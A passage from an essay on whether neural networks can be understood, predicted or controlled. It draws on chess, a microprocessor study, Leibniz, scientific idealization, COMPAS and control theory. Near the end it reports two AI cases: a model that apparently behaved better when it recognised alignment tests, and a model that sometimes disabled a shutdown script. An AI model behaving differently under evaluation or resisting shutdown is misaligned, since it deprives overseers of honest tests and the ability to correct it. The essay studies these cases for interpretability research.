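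But unlike the chess program, networks can be run, so a developer can usually find out how a network will respond to an input by trying it. Each trial tests only one input, and does not show what the network would do with inputs nobody has thought of. If the system can take actions in the world, a trial may also cause the harm that the developer wanted to predict.

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram connects the success of machine learning to computational irreducibility. As *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) summarises his argument, a system that had to be understandable could not use irreducible processes and would lose their power. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) gives a different reason to expect learned systems to be irreducible. They probably settle on the method that takes the least effort, so if there were an easier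 way to get the same results, they would already be using it. For example, a system that learned to work out the currents in an electrical circuit would use something like Ohm's law rather than track the electrons.

This argument holds only if training finds the easiest method, or comes close. Researchers have found duplicated components in language models, which makes that doubtful. Even if there were no easier way to do everything a network does, particular questions about it might still be easy to answer.

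People sometimes cite Leibniz's mill here. In the *Monadology* (1714), Leibniz imagined a machine that could think and perceive, so large that a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing one another but nothing to explain perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to simple substances and not to machinery. He did not claim that the visitor would be unable to predict how the parts would move, so the passage is not evidence that a fully known mechanism can be unpredictable.

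### A computer chip studied as if it were a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017) ran a more useful test on a machine that engineers already understood. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they applied standard methods from neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had already photographed the chip's silicon through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip as it started up three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and recorded the state of every transistor. Neuroscientists have far less complete data about a brain, and they rarely have a correct answer to compare their results with.

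One common way to study a brain is to see what an animal can no longer do after damage to one area. Jonas and Kording tried this on the chip by forcing each transistor in turn to stay on and checking whether each game still drew its first picture. They found 1,560 transistors that stopped all the games, 200 that stopped two, and 186 that stopped only one. The transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, and a game may or may not depend on a given one while it is starting up. It would therefore be wrong to call a transistor that stops only *Donkey Kong* a *Donkey Kong* transistor.

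Other methods had similar problems. Some transistors switched on more often when the latest pixel on the screen had a certain brightness, much as some brain cells respond to certain sights, but Jonas and Kording knew that the five transistors they singled out were not directly related to brightness. A statistical test of how parts of the chip influence each other identified some connections correctly. For *Pitfall*, it missed the influence of the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, on the registers, which hold other numbers the chip is using. A method that summarised the activity of the whole chip as six signals identified its clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. These are real parts of how the chip works, but finding them did little to explain how it processes information.

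An engineer would instead explain that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends the right numbers to a unit that does arithmetic, stores the result and fetches the next instruction. This account hardly mentions transistors, and many students learn it. So the experiment supports the claim that complete knowledge of the parts is not enough for understanding, but it gives no reason to think that a good simplification cannot be found. Jonas and Kording blamed the methods. They thought the damage experiments would have meant more if they could have controlled exactly which code the chip was running, and that they could have looked for an adder if they had known that chips contain adders.

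The chip may also be an easier case than a trained network, because its designers built it out of modules with names and purposes. But researchers can make some of the same mistakes with a network. A feature that becomes active whenever a text mentions Texas may have as little to do with the answer as those transistors did with the brightness of the screen. The *Donkey Kong* transistors show that even an intervention can mislead if it shows only that something broke.

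### Understanding how the network learned

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) proposes studying something simpler than the trained network. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but after training it has millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording think that people understand the code but that nobody has a comparable grasp of the weights.

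Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a trained neural network's weights, its adjustable numbers, can be described briefly. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Go players have long tried to explain their game in books, largely without success, because any small set of rules leaves out a great many others that together matter a lot. Recognising ordinary objects may be even harder to summarise, because so much of what people know about them is arbitrary. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and one in a famous song is red. These facts don't follow from any principle, so a system that knows them has to store them. Lillicrap and Kording report that engineers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 weights, and that even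 the small versions made no sense to a human reader.

One proposal is to understand a network through how its units connect, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, the rule for adjusting the weights and the source of the data. This gives people real control over what they build, because they can change the design or replace the data and train again, and they can often predict what sort of network they will get. Knowing the source of the data can also explain a fault, as it did for the networks that relied on markers on chest X-rays.

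The training code, though, has the same weakness as Zermelo's program when it is used to explain one finished network. It is short and produces the whole network, but a person cannot tell from reading it how the network will respond to a new input. Lillicrap and Kording take this as a reason to aim lower for now. They allow that researchers may one day find a language for describing trained networks. As a demanding test of that language, they suggest that engineers should be able to use it to write a network that plays Go or recognises images, without training one.

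### Facts that do not require following the play

Feynman also asked how physicists can tell whether they have the right rules if they cannot follow the game, and he gave three answers. Sometimes a corner of the board has so few pieces that a person can work out exactly what must happen. Sometimes a less specific rule follows from the rules of the game and can be checked. Sometimes a rough idea is enough. For example, an onlooker may not know why the champion Alexander Alekhine moved a certain piece, but can see that he is gathering his pieces around his king to protect it.

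Feynman's example of a less specific rule is that a bishop always stays on squares of one colour. If we number the columns and rows of the board from 1 to 8, a bishop that moves *k* squares changes both its column number and its row number by *k*, up or down. The sum of the two numbers therefore changes by 2*k*, 0 or −2*k*, all of which are even. The sum is even on squares of one colour and odd on squares of the other, so the bishop can never reach a square of the other colour. This is true however long the game lasts and however well the players play, and we can know it without predicting any moves.

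Something similar is possible for systems that may be irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, took cellular automata that seem to have no shortcut and looked for simpler rules that would describe their large-scale behaviour. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) explains the condition that such a rule has to meet. Running the original system and then blurring the result must give the same picture as blurring the starting row and then applying the new rule:

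*C*(*F*ᵗ(*x*)) = *G*(*C*(*x*))

Here *x* is the starting row, *F*ᵗ is *t* steps of the original rule, *C* is the blurring and *G* is the new rule. Israeli and Goldenfeld found such new rules even for automata they regarded as irreducible. Rule 110, which can in principle carry out any computation, became much simpler and predictable. But the blurring discards information, which may include what someone wanted to know.

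Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a brain can be described by a few numbers, as a gas can be by its temperature and pressure. That works for a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past. Brain cells may each be different, and may keep traces of what happened to them long ago. They conclude that no compact model could do what a brain does in a complicated world. This may well be right, but a coarse description does not have to do the same job as the original. The rule about bishops is true and sometimes useful, even though it is not enough to play chess with.

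Some facts about neural networks are as certain as the rule about bishops, because they follow from how the parts connect, whatever the weights are. A classifier with 1,000 possible labels will never produce a label outside that set. A language model that reads at most 100,000 words at a time cannot respond directly to a word further back. A model that does not receive a patient's age cannot use the recorded age, although it may guess it from other information.

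Developers can predict other things only on average. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes scaling laws, which relate a network's error at the end of training to computing power, amount of data or model size. The error falls roughly as a power of these quantities, so a developer can estimate how well a larger language model will guess the next word overall without foreseeing any particular guess. These laws are observed patterns, and developers can learn little from them about when a network will fail. According to the paper, theory often cannot specify in advance the conditions under which a network will stay reliable.

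A third group of facts resembles the remark about Alekhine. Someone who knows that a chess program looks many moves ahead and prefers positions in which it is winning can predict that it will beat a beginner, but not which moves it will make. The program's past results would justify the same prediction. Looking inside matters more when past results may be a poor guide. Suppose researchers found a part of a language model that registered whether the model was being tested, and that changing this part altered much of what the model did next. They would have good reason to distrust its behaviour in tests, even if they could not predict any of its answers. Finding such a part might take a lot of luck, and failing to find one would not show that the model had none.

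Showing that a network will never do a certain thing, for any input, is much harder. Adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause a network to make a mistake, are easy to construct but hard to describe or prevent in general. A developer can sometimes avoid this problem by restricting what the network can do. A program with no connection to a hospital's drug cabinet cannot open it, and nobody needs to understand the program's weights to know this.

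Even the rule that a bishop stays on one color has an apparent exception. Feynman describes an observer who sees a bishop stay on red squares for a long time and then finds it on a black one. While the observer was not watching closely, the other player captured the bishop, and a pawn reached the far side of the board and became a new bishop on a black square. The limit on how far back a language model can read has a similar exception, because the software around the model may save notes from an old conversation and insert them into a new one. A person who knows only the simple rules will not expect these exceptions, but can say exactly when they might happen after also learning how pawns promote and what the software saves.

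## The argument that a simplification can be understood only through the original

People constantly reason with words and symbols without thinking about their meanings. In *Meditations on Knowledge, Truth and Ideas* (1684, translated by Jonathan Bennett in 2004), Leibniz argued that people can hardly avoid this, and that it sometimes leads them to believe they understand things that could not exist.

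Leibniz ranked kinds of knowledge. Someone who remembers a flower too poorly to recognise it again has only a dim notion of it. Most people easily recognise red but cannot list what they recognise it by or explain it to a blind man. An assayer knows gold better, because he can name marks that distinguish it from everything else, such as its weight, colour and reaction to acid. But he may be unable to say how he recognises the colour. Leibniz called knowledge adequate only when a person has also analysed those marks completely. He was not sure that people have any perfectly adequate knowledge, though he thought their knowledge of numbers came close.

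Even a complete analysis may be too long to hold in mind at once. Leibniz's example is a polygon with a thousand equal sides. People who think about it use the words "side", "equal" and "thousand" without picturing a thousand sides or reflecting on what equality is. They put off explaining the words, "knowing or believing that we have the explanation at our command". Leibniz called this blind or symbolic thinking, and found it in algebra, arithmetic and almost everywhere else. In *Imaginative Animals*, Oliveri (2021) quotes a similar remark by Leibniz to the philosopher Pierre Bayle, that nobody reasons about abstract things without some signs, such as letters, in the imagination.

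Blind thinking often gives correct results. The angles of a polygon with *n* sides add up to (*n* − 2) × 180 degrees, so each angle of a regular thousand-sided figure measures 998 × 180 ÷ 1,000 = 179.64 degrees. People can work this out even if they could not tell a drawing of the figure from a circle. Leibniz held that blind thinking gives understanding of a sort. He therefore called false, or at least ambiguous, some contemporaries' claim that people cannot understand what they say about a thing unless they have an idea of it.

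Leibniz's favourite warning was "the fastest motion", a phrase that seems to make sense but, he argued, describes something impossible. Suppose a wheel turns with the fastest motion, and one spoke is extended beyond the rim. The end of that spoke travels further than the rim in each turn, so it moves faster, and the rim's motion was not the fastest. Physicists now think that there is a greatest speed, that of light, and that no rim could reach it. In his own example of careless thinking, Leibniz had assumed without examination that a longer spoke could always turn at the same rate.

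Leibniz advised against drawing conclusions from a definition before knowing that the thing it defines is possible. People can establish this by analysing the definition completely and finding no contradiction, or by experience, since whatever exists must be possible. He thought that they mostly rely on experience. A simplification has to pass a harder test, because it can be free of contradictions and still be wrong about the system it is meant to explain.

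Labels can create the same false confidence. The online essay *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* discusses a small causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either can wet the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery. The diagram looks very easy to understand, but the calculations do not depend on the labels, and the same mathematics could describe how room temperature and exercise affect someone's sleep. Replacing the labels with random strings would make the diagram look much more obscure without changing its content. A reader who sees a box labelled "Texas" in a diagram of a neural network may likewise believe that somebody could explain the label on demand. The essay's title goes too far, as one commenter objected, since five unlabelled quantities are easier to make sense of than 5,000.

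### The paradox as an argument

These worries can be turned into an argument that simplifications never help anyone. The version below is a reconstruction. Leibniz did not make this argument, and later writers who come close to it defend only parts of it.

1. To rely safely on a simplification, a person must know where it agrees with the original.
2. To know where it agrees, the person must understand the original.
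3. A person who understands the original does not need the simplification.
4. Therefore a simplification is unsafe for people who do not understand the original and superfluous for people who do.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to find a false premise.

Making a simplification more complete can make it safer, but it also makes it harder to understand. This is Bonini's paradox, named after the business professor Charles Bonini. John Dutton and William Starbuck wrote that as a model becomes more realistic, it becomes as difficult to understand as the processes it represents. The poet Paul Valéry had similarly written in 1942 that what is simple is always false and what is not simple is unusable. Lewis Carroll and Jorge Luis Borges both told stories about a map as large as the country it showed. Frigg and Nguyen (2017) take these stories to show that a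 representation need not be a copy. Adding detail is therefore a poor substitute for knowing where a simple model goes wrong, though the paradox does not settle whether a person can know this.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that simplifications are unsafe. She reasons that an explanation completely faithful to a model would equal the model, and nobody would then need the original. Any explanation that differs from the model must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 percent, and a user who does not know which cases those are cannot trust it for any individual case.

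Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that courts in the United States use to estimate how likely someone is to be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simpler formula to its scores, found that the formula depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and similar facts, which are correlated with race. A rule that predicts people will be arrested "because they are black" could match many of the scores and still be wrong about how COMPAS calculated them.

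Rudin's claim that a perfect explanation would equal the original is weaker than her point about COMPAS, because two accounts can give the same answers but differ greatly in length. For example, a parabola's three coefficients can replace a list of 1,000 heights along it. A 10 percent error rate also matters much less if the user knows where the errors are. If a simplification of a medical model failed only for children, doctors could use it safely for adults.

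Rudin would rather avoid the problem by building simple models from the start. One such model uses three rules to predict arrests within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. She reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS. When a simple model performs well enough, it can be used directly, so there is no complex original to compare it with. This approach doesn't help someone who has to deal with an existing language model.

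### Reading a simplification correctly

A person also has to know which parts of a simplification to take seriously. Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, holds that a reader needs a "translation manual" to interpret an idealized model. On his view, the model should be read as meaning that the omitted details make no difference. If a model in economics assumes perfectly rational people, it should be read as meaning that irrationality does not affect the result. He adds that this is often far from obvious. Studying the model cannot show whether irrationality affects the result, because the model leaves irrationality out.

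In *Mirrors without warnings*, Frigg and Nguyen (2019) call the rule for reading a model its key. A reader of a world map with a scale of 1 millimetre to 10 miles uses the scale to convert the distance of about 40 centimetres between Chicago and London into 4,000 miles. In *Maps, models, and representation*, Nguyen and Frigg (2022) argue that maps and scientific models represent things in the same way. Some keys are much harder to work out than a scale. Engineers who drag a model boat through a tank cannot scale up the resistance they measure in proportion to the real ship's size, because viscosity affects small objects disproportionately. They find the right conversion only through long study.

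A car's wing mirror makes the cars behind look further away than they are, so manufacturers often engrave a warning on the glass. Scientific models rarely carry such warnings, but Frigg and Nguyen think that keys for interpreting them still exist in the habits of a profession, and that students learn them on the job. This gives the paradox some support, because an outsider may have the model without the key, and the people who worked out the key needed to know something about the original.

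### Checking without understanding

The argument's weakest claim is that a person must understand the original to know where a simplification agrees with it. People can compare two answers without knowing how either was produced. Physicists accepted Niels Bohr's model of the atom largely because its predictions came close to their measurements, although they knew several of its assumptions were false. Neural networks are easier to test than atoms because developers can run them.

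A system with 10 yes-or-no inputs has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible cases. A program can run the original and the simplification on every case and list the disagreements. Someone who reads that list will know exactly where the two agree, even if that person has no idea how the original works.

With 100 yes-or-no inputs there are 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion cases a second, the program would need about 40 trillion years, so the user has to settle for a sample. Suppose that the original and the simplification disagree in a fraction *e* of all cases. The chance that *n* cases picked at random include no disagreement is

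(1 − *e*)ⁿ

For *e* = 0.001 and *n* = 3,000 this is about 0.05, so a user who tries 3,000 random cases and finds no disagreement can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1 percent. The number of possible inputs does not appear in the formula, so a sample of 3,000 is as informative about a huge system as about a small one. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million cases, which is often feasible with a network but rarely with patients.

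But this bound holds only for new cases drawn in the same way as the sample. Suppose that a simplification fails for every child and that one patient in 2,000 at a clinic is a child. A sample of 3,000 patients from the clinic has about a 22 percent chance of including no children. The simplification would then pass the test but be wrong about every patient at a children's hospital.

The sample also doesn't limit how bad the worst case can be. An error rate of 0.1 percent over 1.3 × 10³⁰ cases allows more than 10²⁷ disagreements, and the user doesn't know what they are. Suppose that a network behaves differently only when 50 of its inputs form one particular pattern. A random case contains the pattern about once in 10¹⁵ tries, so no practical sample is likely to include it, but someone who knows the pattern can produce it every time. To rule out such a case, a developer needs a proof about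 the network or a way to keep those inputs from reaching it.

Testing agreement also requires a simplification that makes definite predictions. A short list of rules gives an answer for each case, which a program can compare with the original's. The sentence "this feature stands for Texas" gives no answer until someone decides what would count against it, which amounts to supplying a key. The tester also has to choose what to compare. Comparing more scores would not be enough to show whether COMPAS uses race. The tester would have to change a defendant's recorded race, if the program has such an input, and keep everything else the same. This still does not require understanding the program, but it does require access to it, which may be difficult to get because COMPAS belongs to a company.

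### Checking one simplification against another

Most sciences have no complete model of their subject that anyone can run. Some philosophers have concluded that scientists cannot be expected to check their idealizations, since checking would mean putting back everything that a model leaves out. In *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, Luo and Chua (2026) agree that nobody has a full account of any real system, but argue that a less idealized model is enough for checking an idealization.

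Bohr's model of the hydrogen atom is the main example for this argument. It treated the electron as a particle that obeys Newton's mechanics, although electrons in the lowest orbits move fast enough for relativity to matter slightly. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld produced a version that included relativity. Its results approach Bohr's when the electron moves much slower than light, and it predicted small splittings in the lines of hydrogen's spectrum that Bohr's version had missed. Physicists could now tell when it was safe to ignore relativity. Both versions still treated the proton as having no internal structure, and physicists had no theory of what was inside it until decades later.

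The Hardy–Weinberg model in genetics shows the same procedure with simpler mathematics. If a gene has two forms, *A* and *a*, with shares *p* and *q* in a population, the model predicts that a share *p*² of the next generation will have two copies of *A*, 2*pq* one of each, and *q*² two copies of *a*. For *p* = 0.6, these shares are 36, 48 and 16 percent. The model assumes an infinite population, so chance never changes the shares. Frigg and Nguyen read this assumption as the claim that the population is large enough for chance to be negligible.

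In a less idealized model, with *N* individuals who still mate at random, chance typically moves the share of *A* by about √(*pq*/2*N*) in one generation. For *p* = 0.6, that is about 5 percentage points in a population of 50, and about half a point in a population of 5,000. A biologist can therefore ignore chance over one generation in the larger population but not in the smaller one. Over thousands of generations, the small shifts may add up to a big change even in the larger population. The biologist has learned all this from a model that still ignores mutation, migration and natural selection.

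The less idealized model may be wrong too. Luo and Chua accept that such checks justify a model only within certain limits, and they also count comparison with measurements as a check. So the series of models does not have to continue until someone understands everything.

A more serious difficulty is that some models may not have separate true and false parts. *Models Don't Decompose That Way* argues that the assumptions of an idealized model often interact to distort nearly everything it represents. Removing the falsehoods one at a time might then leave no usable model. If the paper is right, nobody can list the parts of such a model that agree with the original. But people can still compare the model's results with the world, and for many purposes only the results need to agree.

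### Leaving the check to someone else

One person can check a simplification and another can use it. Drivers can use a wing mirror without knowing any optics because the manufacturer knew enough to engrave the warning that objects are closer than they appear. Similarly, one team could test a simplified account of a network and publish it with the range of cases it covers, and others could use it within that range.

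This makes a simplification safer to use, but it may not give the user much understanding. Strevens imagines someone who has learned from a reliable source that Newton's laws entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but who cannot see how. This person knows an important fact but, in Strevens's view, still does not understand Kepler's laws. The numbered argument is about relying on a simplification, so a reliable source's word is enough to answer it, but understanding also requires following the reasoning.

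The arrangement also fails if the user never sees the warning. COMPAS scores do not account for the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to weigh separately. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A judge who assumes the score already includes it is like a driver who has never seen the warning on the mirror. A careful test can also miss mistakes made in everyday use. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers about each defendant, so if staff mistyped one answer in a hundred, about 73 percent of the forms would contain at least one error.

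### How much understanding the argument requires

The argument depends on an ambiguity in "understand the original". If the phrase means complete understanding, it is plainly false that only people who understand the original can know where a simplification agrees with it, as the tests on networks and the history of Bohr's model both show. It is much more plausible that people need some understanding of the original to judge a simplification, but people with only some understanding can still learn a lot from one. A chess player who sees why a queen is worth more than a rook knows something about when the piece values will mislead, and still needs them.

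We would still need simplifications even if we knew everything about a system. Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, argues that too much information hides patterns, and that many real patterns show up only under idealizing assumptions. Suppose a biologist has a perfect record of a population in which a gene has two forms, *A* and *a*. In the record, 45 percent of people have two copies of *A*, 30 percent have one of each form, and 25 percent have two copies of *a*. The share of *A* is 60 percent (45 plus half of 30), so the Hardy–Weinberg model predicts that 48 percent should have one of each. The gap between 48 and 30 suggests that something is going on, perhaps that the population consists of two groups that rarely interbreed. The biologist already had every fact about the population, but needed a false model to see that there was something to explain.

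If understanding comes in degrees, people can also build it gradually. Strevens says that someone understands a theory better the more phenomena they can explain with it, and Leibniz thought that knowledge is intuitive to the extent that a person can keep its parts in mind at once. A beginner can start with a crude account, notice where it fails, and use the failures to find a better one. The paradox would be inescapable only if people had to understand the whole original before they could learn anything from a simplification.

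This gradual process can go wrong if nothing in it comes from the original. Strevens discusses creationists who believe that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year. Like the astrologer, they may have a coherent account, but learning more of it would not help them understand the canyon, because for that they would need to look at the rocks.

### Questions that nobody has tested

Part of the argument holds, because a simplification that agrees with the original on one question may be wrong on another. Brian Weatherson (2004), in *Idealisations in Economics*, points out that the gas model without collisions works well for Boyle's law but would be badly wrong about how fast a gas spreads from an open container, because collisions slow the spreading a great deal. The number of collisions is the same in both cases, so no one could tell by counting them whether it was safe to leave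 them out.

Weatherson raises this point against the economist Milton Friedman, who defended models in which people always choose what is best for them. Friedman argued that false assumptions do no harm if a model's predictions come true. Weatherson largely agrees, but objects to Friedman treating the assumption's success in some areas of economics as evidence that it would work in others, such as explaining discrimination in job markets. Weatherson replies that an assumption that is harmless for one question can seriously mislead economists about another, so they would have to test each new prediction separately.

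In a comment on the essay, Bob McGrew pointed out that people can do better if they know why an idealization works. Collisions scatter molecules at random, so they hardly change the average number that hit the walls of a container in a given time. A model without collisions should therefore be good for any question that depends only on such averages, but this gives no reason to trust it about how a gas spreads. Weatherson agreed that such inferences are stronger when the two questions are closely related.

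McGrew's reason is a fact about real gases that nobody could learn from the simplified model alone, though a person can grasp it without tracking individual molecules. Someone who knows why the omitted details did not matter can often tell in advance whether they will matter for a new kind of question, whereas test results alone would have to be supplemented with new tests. Changing a neural network raises a new kind of question. A list of rules may match a network's answers in 3,000 random cases, but if developers then alter some of the weights, those results cannot be used to predict what the altered network will do. The developers can run the tests again after the change, but to know the outcome beforehand they would need some idea of what the weights were doing.

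## The view that prediction and control do not need understanding

Developers who change a network can run it again to see whether it does what they want. If it does, they may not care what the weights were doing, just as a gardener with a good crop may not care how tomato plants work. Some philosophers and engineers think this attitude is reasonable in much of science and technology. They agree that understanding is valuable, but deny that people need it to predict or control a system.

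### Reading movements from the brain

In *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, Mazviita Chirimuuta (2018) argues that as models of brain activity have become better at prediction, scientists have gained less understanding from them. One of her examples is a device that lets a paralysed person move a cursor or a robotic arm. Electrodes record the activity of cells in the motor cortex, and a program called a decoder infers the intended movement from the recordings.

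For nearly three decades, decoders could use a simple method from 1986. It assumes that each cell has a preferred direction, and that its firing rises and falls with the cosine of the angle between that direction and the one in which the person intends to move. The decoder draws an arrow for each cell in its preferred direction, makes it longer the more the cell fires above its usual rate, and adds up the arrows. If a cell fires below its usual rate, its arrow is reversed. Suppose four cells prefer right, up, left and down, and the person intends to move 30 degrees above horizontal. Relative to their usual rates, the cells' signals are 0.87, 0.5, −0.87 and −0.5. The arrows add up to 1.73 to the right and 1 upwards, which is 30 degrees above horizontal.

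The method also assumes that the preferred directions are evenly spread, and neuroscientists now believe that both assumptions are false. With a second cell that prefers right, the same intention would give 2.6 to the right and 1 upwards, moving the cursor at only 21 degrees. But a person who sees the cursor going too low can aim higher, at about 41 degrees, to get the intended 30. Chirimuuta reports that the brain compensates for the uneven spread when people use such a decoder live. When researchers use the same method to reconstruct movements from old recordings, nobody can correct the aim, so the error is plain.

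Newer decoders include artificial neural networks, which predict better but are much harder to follow. Chirimuuta judges them by a test from the philosopher Henk de Regt, which counts a theory as intelligible to scientists if they can see roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. The sum of the arrows passes, because anyone can see that it will move right if the cells that prefer right fire more. An oracle that was always correct but gave no reasons would fail.

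Chirimuuta concludes that predictive accuracy and understanding trade off. Her cases are good evidence that a model can predict accurately without being intelligible. They are weaker evidence for a general trade-off, because she notes that simple models of brain cells used to provide both prediction and understanding, at least under limited experimental conditions. De Regt's test also depends on what scientists know and can do, so a model that is opaque today may become more intelligible.

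### Trusting a method for its record

People who use an opaque decoder still need some reason to rely on it. The philosopher of science Juan Durán and his colleague Nico Formanek proposed one for computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They start from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On this theory, people can trust their eyesight without knowing any optics. Scientists can likewise trust a simulation nobody could check line by line, if they have good reason to think it reliable.

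Durán and Formanek describe four sources of reasons to believe a program's results. Engineers can check that the program solves its equations correctly and that the results match measurements. Researchers can see whether different models agree and how well similar methods have performed. Experts can also judge whether the model makes sense, which requires some understanding from them but not from the user. Durán and Karin Jongsma later applied the theory to medical algorithms, adding that a doctor with good reason to believe an algorithm's result must still decide whether acting on it is right for the patient.

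However, a process is reliable only under certain circumstances. The pneumonia model's record, for example, would have been a poor guide to its performance after a hospital changed how it treated patients with asthma. Retraining a network also creates a new process, so developers must decide how much of the old one's record still applies. They can judge this better if they know what the retraining changed.

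### What a controller needs

Control requires a suitable response to whatever may happen. W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, worked out a limit on this in the 1950s, which he called the law of requisite variety. Suppose that six disturbances can affect a system, and that its operator has two possible responses:

| Disturbance | Outcome under response A | Outcome under response B |
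|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* | *d* |
| 2 | *b* | *e* |
| 3 | *c* | *f* |
| 4 | *d* | *a* |
| 5 | *e* | *b* |
| 6 | *f* | *c* |

The operator can choose A for the first three disturbances and B for the others, which leaves three outcomes, *a*, *b* and *c*. No strategy leaves fewer. With two responses to six disturbances, the operator must use at least one of the responses for three or more, and under a single response different disturbances lead to different outcomes. In general,

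number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

The operator would need six responses to hold this system to a single outcome. The law does not apply when one response deals with several disturbances in the same way. For example, a roof keeps out rain, hail and snow, so the people under it do not need to know which is falling.

The law also limits what people can do with a simplification. If an account of the system sorts the six disturbances into only two kinds, a person who relies on it can choose only one response for each kind, even with a hundred buttons. But the operator only has to tell the disturbances apart and look up the response to each. Someone with the complete table of chess moves could control a game in the same way.

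Roger Conant and Ashby seemed to ask for more in 1970, in a paper called *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They measured how much the outcomes vary by their entropy, which for outcomes with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on is

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same. Conant and Ashby called a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy as low as possible.

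Suppose that outcome *a* occurs 60 percent of the time and *b* 40 percent, so the entropy is 0.97 bits. In one state of the system, the regulator chooses at random between a response that leads to *a* and one that leads to *b*. If it always chose the first, *a* might occur 70 percent of the time, and the entropy would fall to 0.88 bits. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes responses that lead to different outcomes in the same state. If two responses lead to the same outcome, it can drop one and become simpler. So the simplest optimal regulator always responds to a given state in the same way:

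response = *h*(state of the system)

In the theorem, a model is only this function *h*, which can discard almost everything about the system. For example, a thermostat that turns on the heating below 20 degrees reduces all possible temperatures to two cases. If one response were best in every state, *h* would be constant, and the model would contain no information about the system. Low entropy also does not guarantee a good outcome, since a house that is always freezing has an entropy of zero.

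A controller with many different goals may need a more detailed model. Jonathan Richens and colleagues argued in *General Agents Need World Models* (2025) that, under certain assumptions, an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment, and that one can reconstruct those predictions from its choices. But the model may be somewhere in the agent's weights, and neither theorem implies that the people who built or use the agent understand the agent or its environment.

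### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to aim at reverse-engineering whole neural networks, but announced late in 2025 that it had changed course. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a practical problem, finding a task on today's models that stands in for it, and trying the simplest methods first. The team still regards complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several, but thinks researchers should judge it by what it lets them do.

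The main example is a test of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model misbehaved in none of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, apparently because it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers at Anthropic then used steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity while it runs. They compared the activity produced by two contrasting prompts, took the difference as a direction *v* for awareness of being tested, and subtracted some multiple *α* of it from the activity *h*:

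*h*′ = *h* − *αv*

The model now misbehaved in about 8 percent of cases. Google DeepMind points out that the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model. The direction came from a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders, which had taken years of research, did no better.

However, the researchers thought that the model recognised tests and behaved better as a result. Without this explanation, they would have had no reason to look for the direction. So the case supports the claim that people can control a system with very little understanding, but not the claim that they can do so with none.

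In another example, the team investigated why the model Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The model had been told that it would be shut down before it finished solving its mathematics problems. The team read the reasoning the model wrote before acting and concluded that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The researchers found this remedy by working out a reason for the behaviour, without examining the network's internal activity.

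Simple methods have also worked well for prediction. A linear probe works like one extra unit that detects a chosen property in a network's internal activity. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Nanda discussed experiments in which probes detected harmful requests better than more sophisticated methods. According to the interview's summary, the probes were 99.9 percent accurate even on requests disguised to get past the model's refusals. Classifiers built from sparse autoencoders largely failed to cope better with unfamiliar data, though his team had expected them to because people could interpret them.

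Since then, the team has worked a good deal on behaviour and training data. Summaries of its 2026 updates on the page of team researcher Josh Engels describe very simple agents that reliably find interesting differences in how two models behave. The team also traced many of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to supervised fine-tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns to imitate example responses, and then looked at filtering the examples. Tracing a property to a stage of training gives a useful explanation, even if it leaves out what happens inside the network.

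Orgad, Barez and colleagues similarly argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that interpretability research should be judged by the decisions and interventions it makes possible. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that searching for mechanistic explanations is worthwhile at all. Critics worry that judging research by its practical uses will discourage important discoveries. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. Another replied that most progress comes from small practical steps. Both may be right, since the first comment is about rare breakthroughs rather than ordinary progress.

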